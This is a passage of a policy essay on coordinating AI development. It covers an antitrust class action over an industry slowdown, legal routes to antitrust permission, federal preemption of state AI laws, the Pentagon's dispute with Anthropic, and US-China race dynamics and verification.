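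The plaintiffs have a difficult case. Endorsing a rival's essay isn't an agreement to act, and courts don't infer a conspiracy from similar behavior alone. Anthropic promised to take in evaluators whether or not anyone else did. The plaintiffs will also struggle to put a value on improvements that never arrived, especially since OpenAI had begun releasing GPT-6 Astra only nine days before the essay. But Lehane's remark about weeks of joint work could help them if the talks covered pace as well as technical safety.

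The case is at an early stage. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the other defendants and invoked arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed (Koenig 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). On 16 November, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton 2026) reported that a federal judge had refused to let it split off. The decision was procedural, and no ruling on whether the companies broke the law was publicly known by early December.

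Even a weak lawsuit can discourage a slowdown because the potential damages are large. Suppose 10 million people pay $20 a month, and an illegal agreement makes their subscriptions worth 10% less for six months. They lose $120 million, the damages are tripled to $360 million, and a court can make any one of the companies pay all of it. Given SB 53's low maximum penalties, a developer could risk far more money by keeping a joint promise to slow down than by breaking its own safety framework.

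Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs don't object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. Competition law generally protects such requests, even if the companies make them jointly and hope to hurt a competitor. Rivals may therefore be free to lobby together for a compulsory slowdown that they couldn't lawfully agree on among themselves.

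### Routes to permission

Current and former competition officials have shown little interest in a special antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning the combination would protect established companies from competitors. His predecessor, Lina Khan, pointed out that laws against dangerous products already apply to AI. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, argued that AI companies don't need to coordinate to make their products safe, and that the law already allows legitimate collaboration on safety.

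Kanter's argument is convincing for testing and security, which a company can improve by itself. But it doesn't rebut the case for pacing, where the danger comes from the speed of the whole field.

Stanley Woodward, who now heads the antitrust division, was more open to discussion. He said that the administration was considering updating its guidance on cybersecurity and that any frontier lab could have a meeting. No lab had asked for one by 17 September, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. The companies may have done so after Woodward spoke, or may have approached other offices. The exemption they discussed is also broader than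 the narrow waiver Amodei requested in public.

The possible routes differ in what they allow and in how much protection they give:

| Route | What it covers | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department business review | One specific plan that companies describe in advance | The department says whether it currently intends to sue; others still can |
| New federal guidance | General types of cooperation, most likely technical information | Shows how federal agencies expect to act; may influence courts |
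| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Qualifying joint research and production | A rule-of-reason test, and single instead of triple damages if the companies notify the government |
| Statutory exemption | Whatever Congress chooses, possibly including pace | Can stop private and state suits too |
| Direct legal rule | Duties that each developer must meet | Companies need no agreement with each other |

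A business review would suit a plan to share safety tests, because the companies could show officials exactly what they would exchange. But a review or new guidance would be a poor basis for a long slowdown, since the department can change its mind and neither would stop a suit like *Buist*.

The research act is poorly suited to pacing agreements because its definition of a joint venture generally excludes agreements that restrict members' other research, as a limit on pace would. Two developers could use it to study alignment together, but probably not to promise that neither would start its next training run before June. The act also gives some protection to standards bodies, but not to their member companies.

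Most experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an antitrust exemption, though many wanted guidance. One warned that industries have often used safety as an excuse for standards that limit competition. PYMNTS reports that lawmakers and smaller technology companies also worry about strengthening the largest developers. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. But Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

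Congress has allowed this kind of coordination before. The Defense Production Act offers companies a defense against antitrust claims if they follow a voluntary agreement that the government has arranged and supervised. The federal government used this power in 2020 to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic. A similar law for AI could cover agreements on the pace of development and require officials to attend developers' meetings, but it would still not cover any developer that chose not to join.

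Supporters of enforcement can most easily answer the competition law problem with a direct legal rule, such as the mandatory testing Amodei proposed in June. Every developer would have to obey it, including any that disliked it, and none would need to make an agreement with its rivals. One of the Chamber's experts likewise rejected an exemption but favored regulation before harm occurs. Competition law is therefore a serious obstacle to a private pact but, if anything, a reason for the state to set the rule itself. Until Congress acts, however, companies can lawfully slow down alone but may not be able to promise each other that they will.

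### A federal government that prefers voluntary promises

On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. An executive order can't cancel a state law, so he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones. The list was to include laws that might unconstitutionally force developers to disclose information. SB 53 consists largely of disclosure duties, so it could be a target. Trump also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with laws on the list.

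The administration argued that fifty sets of rules would be especially hard on start-ups, that some states were forcing ideological bias into AI models, and that regulation could make the United States lose its lead over other countries. The first argument is the strongest, although SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply mainly to very large developers and closely resemble each other.

In April 2026 the Justice Department joined xAI's suit against a Colorado law on discrimination by AI systems. The law covers decisions such as hiring and lending, so the case is only indirect evidence of how a court would treat rules on catastrophic risk. The order didn't stop California from acting. Bonta sued OpenAI 11 months later under older state laws.

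In March 2026 the White House sent Congress recommendations for a national AI law. It wanted Congress to override state laws that unduly burden AI and to stop states from regulating how companies develop models. It opposed creating a new federal AI regulator and preferred to rely on existing agencies and industry-led standards. States would keep their general laws, such as those against fraud and consumer harm.

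If Congress followed this plan, California would probably lose SB 53 but keep the law that Bonta used against OpenAI, which bans unfair and deceptive practices. The state could still punish a developer that lied about its safety tests. But it could no longer require a developer to publish a framework, and a developer that says little in public makes few statements that the state could challenge as deceptive.

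Companies can discount the threat of enforcement before such a law passes. In the earlier game-theory example, a state with a 30% chance of punishing a breach needed a fine of 10 points to deter it. If a developer sees a 40% chance that Congress will cancel the state's law before the state can collect, the chance of punishment falls to 18%, and the fine has to be almost 17 points.

The administration's approach relies on promises such as the White House Accord. Tom's Hardware reports that Trump has called the idea of AI taking over the world "a HOAX". A president who doesn't believe in a danger is unlikely to punish a company for ignoring it, even if Congress gives him the power. Supporters of federal enforcement therefore have to consider who will run it.

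The complaint about fifty sets of rules supports a single national rule at least as well as it supports no rule. A national rule can leave states free to go further, as Amodei's outline mostly does. Spreading enforcement across states, courts and federal agencies also makes it harder for one administration to stop it. Congress has shown little enthusiasm for removing state laws without a replacement. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a budget bill of a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI rules.

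A future president could reverse the executive order in a day, whereas repealing a statute takes another act of Congress. But the legislative process that makes a statute hard to repeal also makes it hard to pass now. Even with Democrats in control of Congress, Trump can veto a bill, and overriding him takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. A serious federal backstop probably needs his consent for the next two years.

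### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A government can also press a company to drop a safety commitment. In 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic refused to let its Claude models be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. Early in 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that the company allow all lawful uses. The department said it had no plans for either use, but that a supplier shouldn't decide how the military operates.

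Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth said he would declare the company a "supply-chain risk", a label that would restrict its business with military contractors. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own deal to supply the Pentagon's classified networks.

OpenAI said its agreement included the same two limits, although it accepted the "all lawful purposes" wording that Anthropic had rejected. Altman also asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company. Before the deadline, hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI had signed an open letter urging their employers to stand by the same limits as Anthropic. They wanted a reciprocal commitment because the government could press each company with the threat that a competitor would give in.

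Anthropic sued. On 26 March a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding that they were probably illegal retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. In April, however, a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation under a different statute while it considered the case. Neither ruling was final. Anthropic had kept its two limits, but a rival had the contract.

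Officials reasonably argued that elected governments, not software suppliers, should set military policy. But they could have bought from another company without labeling Anthropic a risk. The label made it dangerous for any developer to keep a promise the government disliked.

The dispute is also a warning about strong enforcement powers. A government that can block a model on safety grounds could threaten to block one because its developer won't do military work. Most supporters of such a power want limits on it, such as a judge's approval, which Anthropic's draft bill requires. Such limits make abuse harder, but a company that depends on the government for its next approval may give in without a formal threat.

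Congress could deal with the original disagreement by writing limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons into law. Every supplier would then offer the military the same terms, so none would lose a contract by insisting on them. Until then, a company can commit to such limits only if it is willing to lose the government as a customer.

### Developers in China

Most leading frontier developers are American, so one federal law could hold most of these rivals to the same rules, but it would reach Chinese developers much less easily. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in early 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. That average is only a rough guide to today's gap, but it is useful for judging how much of their lead American developers might lose under a national rule.

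Suppose Congress requires four weeks of outside testing before each release. If developers keep working on their next models during the tests, every American release is four weeks late, but the delays don't accumulate. The American lead in released models drops from about seven months to six and stays there.

A limit on pace would put American developers at a much greater disadvantage. If they progressed a quarter more slowly while Chinese developers kept their speed, the American lead would shrink by three months every year and disappear after 28 months. If they halved their pace, it would disappear after 14 months. A national rule that enforces testing therefore needn't do much harm to the companies it binds, but one that enforces a long slowdown could harm them a great deal.

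This calculation leaves out what Chinese developers can learn from American models, for instance by *distillation*, which means training one model on another's answers. If American models improved more slowly, Chinese developers would have less to copy. The Indian Express reports that Amodei wants to strengthen this effect by combining a slowdown with action against unauthorized distillation, better protection against model theft, and tighter controls on exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment.

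The New Indian Express sees a tension in asking the United States to both slow down and widen its lead. It cites a model of a two-player race by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one of its four outcomes, "Subversion", the leader pauses while the trailing player sprints to catch up. Subversion ends when the trailing player becomes more worried about a catastrophe, not when it runs short of chips. On that view, telling Chinese developers about accidents like the Hugging Face attack may do more for safety than another export ban. But the model is simplified, and export controls might still allow time for such talks.

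The same model also suggests that leaders make an agreement harder when they describe AI as a contest with one winner. Trump has said that "whoever wins AI, wins". If both governments believe this, each will think falling behind is almost as bad as an accident, and neither will want to slow down first.

The United States and China have at least started to talk. After Trump met President Xi Jinping in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, Reuters reported. China calls the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". An incident channel could make both sides more aware of the danger, and in the Leuven model greater awareness is the way out of the race. But talks between governments do not limit what any company may train.

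Verification is the biggest obstacle to going further. The New Indian Express compares the problem with the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water but allowed them underground, where other countries couldn't reliably detect them. Amodei's suggestions for global coordination range from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons, through a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself, to a full pause. He compares the speed limit to the SALT agreements on nuclear missiles. Satellites could count missile launchers, but a data center looks the same from outside whether its AI is training a successor or answering users' questions.

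The Chinese state newspaper *China Daily* has a different objection. "A global AI-safety framework that excludes China is not quite global," it wrote, as quoted by Tom's Hardware. The paper is an interested party, but it is right that Beijing has little reason to enforce rules that American companies drew up without China. The Chinese government could enforce such rules on its own developers if it wanted to, since it already requires many public chatbot providers to register and pass a security assessment, mostly to control what the chatbots tell people.

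Countries can also influence foreign developers by controlling access to their markets. The EU's AI Act applies to a Chinese company that offers its models in Europe just as it does to a French one, and SB 53 probably has a similar reach. The Montreal Protocol went further by restricting trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out of the treaty, which gave them a reason to join. Governments could similarly keep a model off their markets unless its developer had passed the same tests as everyone else.

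Restricting market access can put useful pressure on AI companies that want to sell abroad, but it would work less well for AI than it did for CFCs. Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, and a regulator can stop American cloud companies from hosting a banned model but can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. A country that wants advanced AI mainly for its army may not care about foreign customers, so restricting market access would put little pressure on its government.

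Supporters of national enforcement can act before there is a treaty, because a law on testing and security protects Americans from American models whatever China does. To limit pace, they could start with a short slowdown and let an agency relax it if Chinese developers came close to catching up. In the repeated game described earlier, this provision also restores the threat of retaliation that a one-sided law removes. The agency would need a reliable estimate of the American lead, but companies that want to go faster and officials who fear losing would both have reasons to understate it.
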